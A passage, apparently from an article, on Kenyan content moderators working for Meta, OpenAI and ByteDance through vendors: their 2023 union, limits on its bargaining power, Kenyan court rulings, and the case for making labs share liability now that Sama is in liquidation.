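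In May 2023 more than 150 workers on contracts for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, agreed to form Africa's first content moderators' union. A union could bargain over what troubled Sama's workers most, such as the number of passages in a shift. But it has little bargaining power if the vendor can't afford its demands or the customer can move the work to another country.

The Kenyan courts have shown that an interim order can keep wages coming for a time, and that a foreign technology company can't avoid a lawsuit simply by hiring through a vendor. Making labs share liability for unpaid wages and injuries would go further, because workers could still recover money after a vendor closed and labs would have a financial reason to inspect their suppliers. The moderators' case could establish shared liability in Kenya, but with Sama in liquidation, the moderators may need to win against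 Meta to benefit from it.
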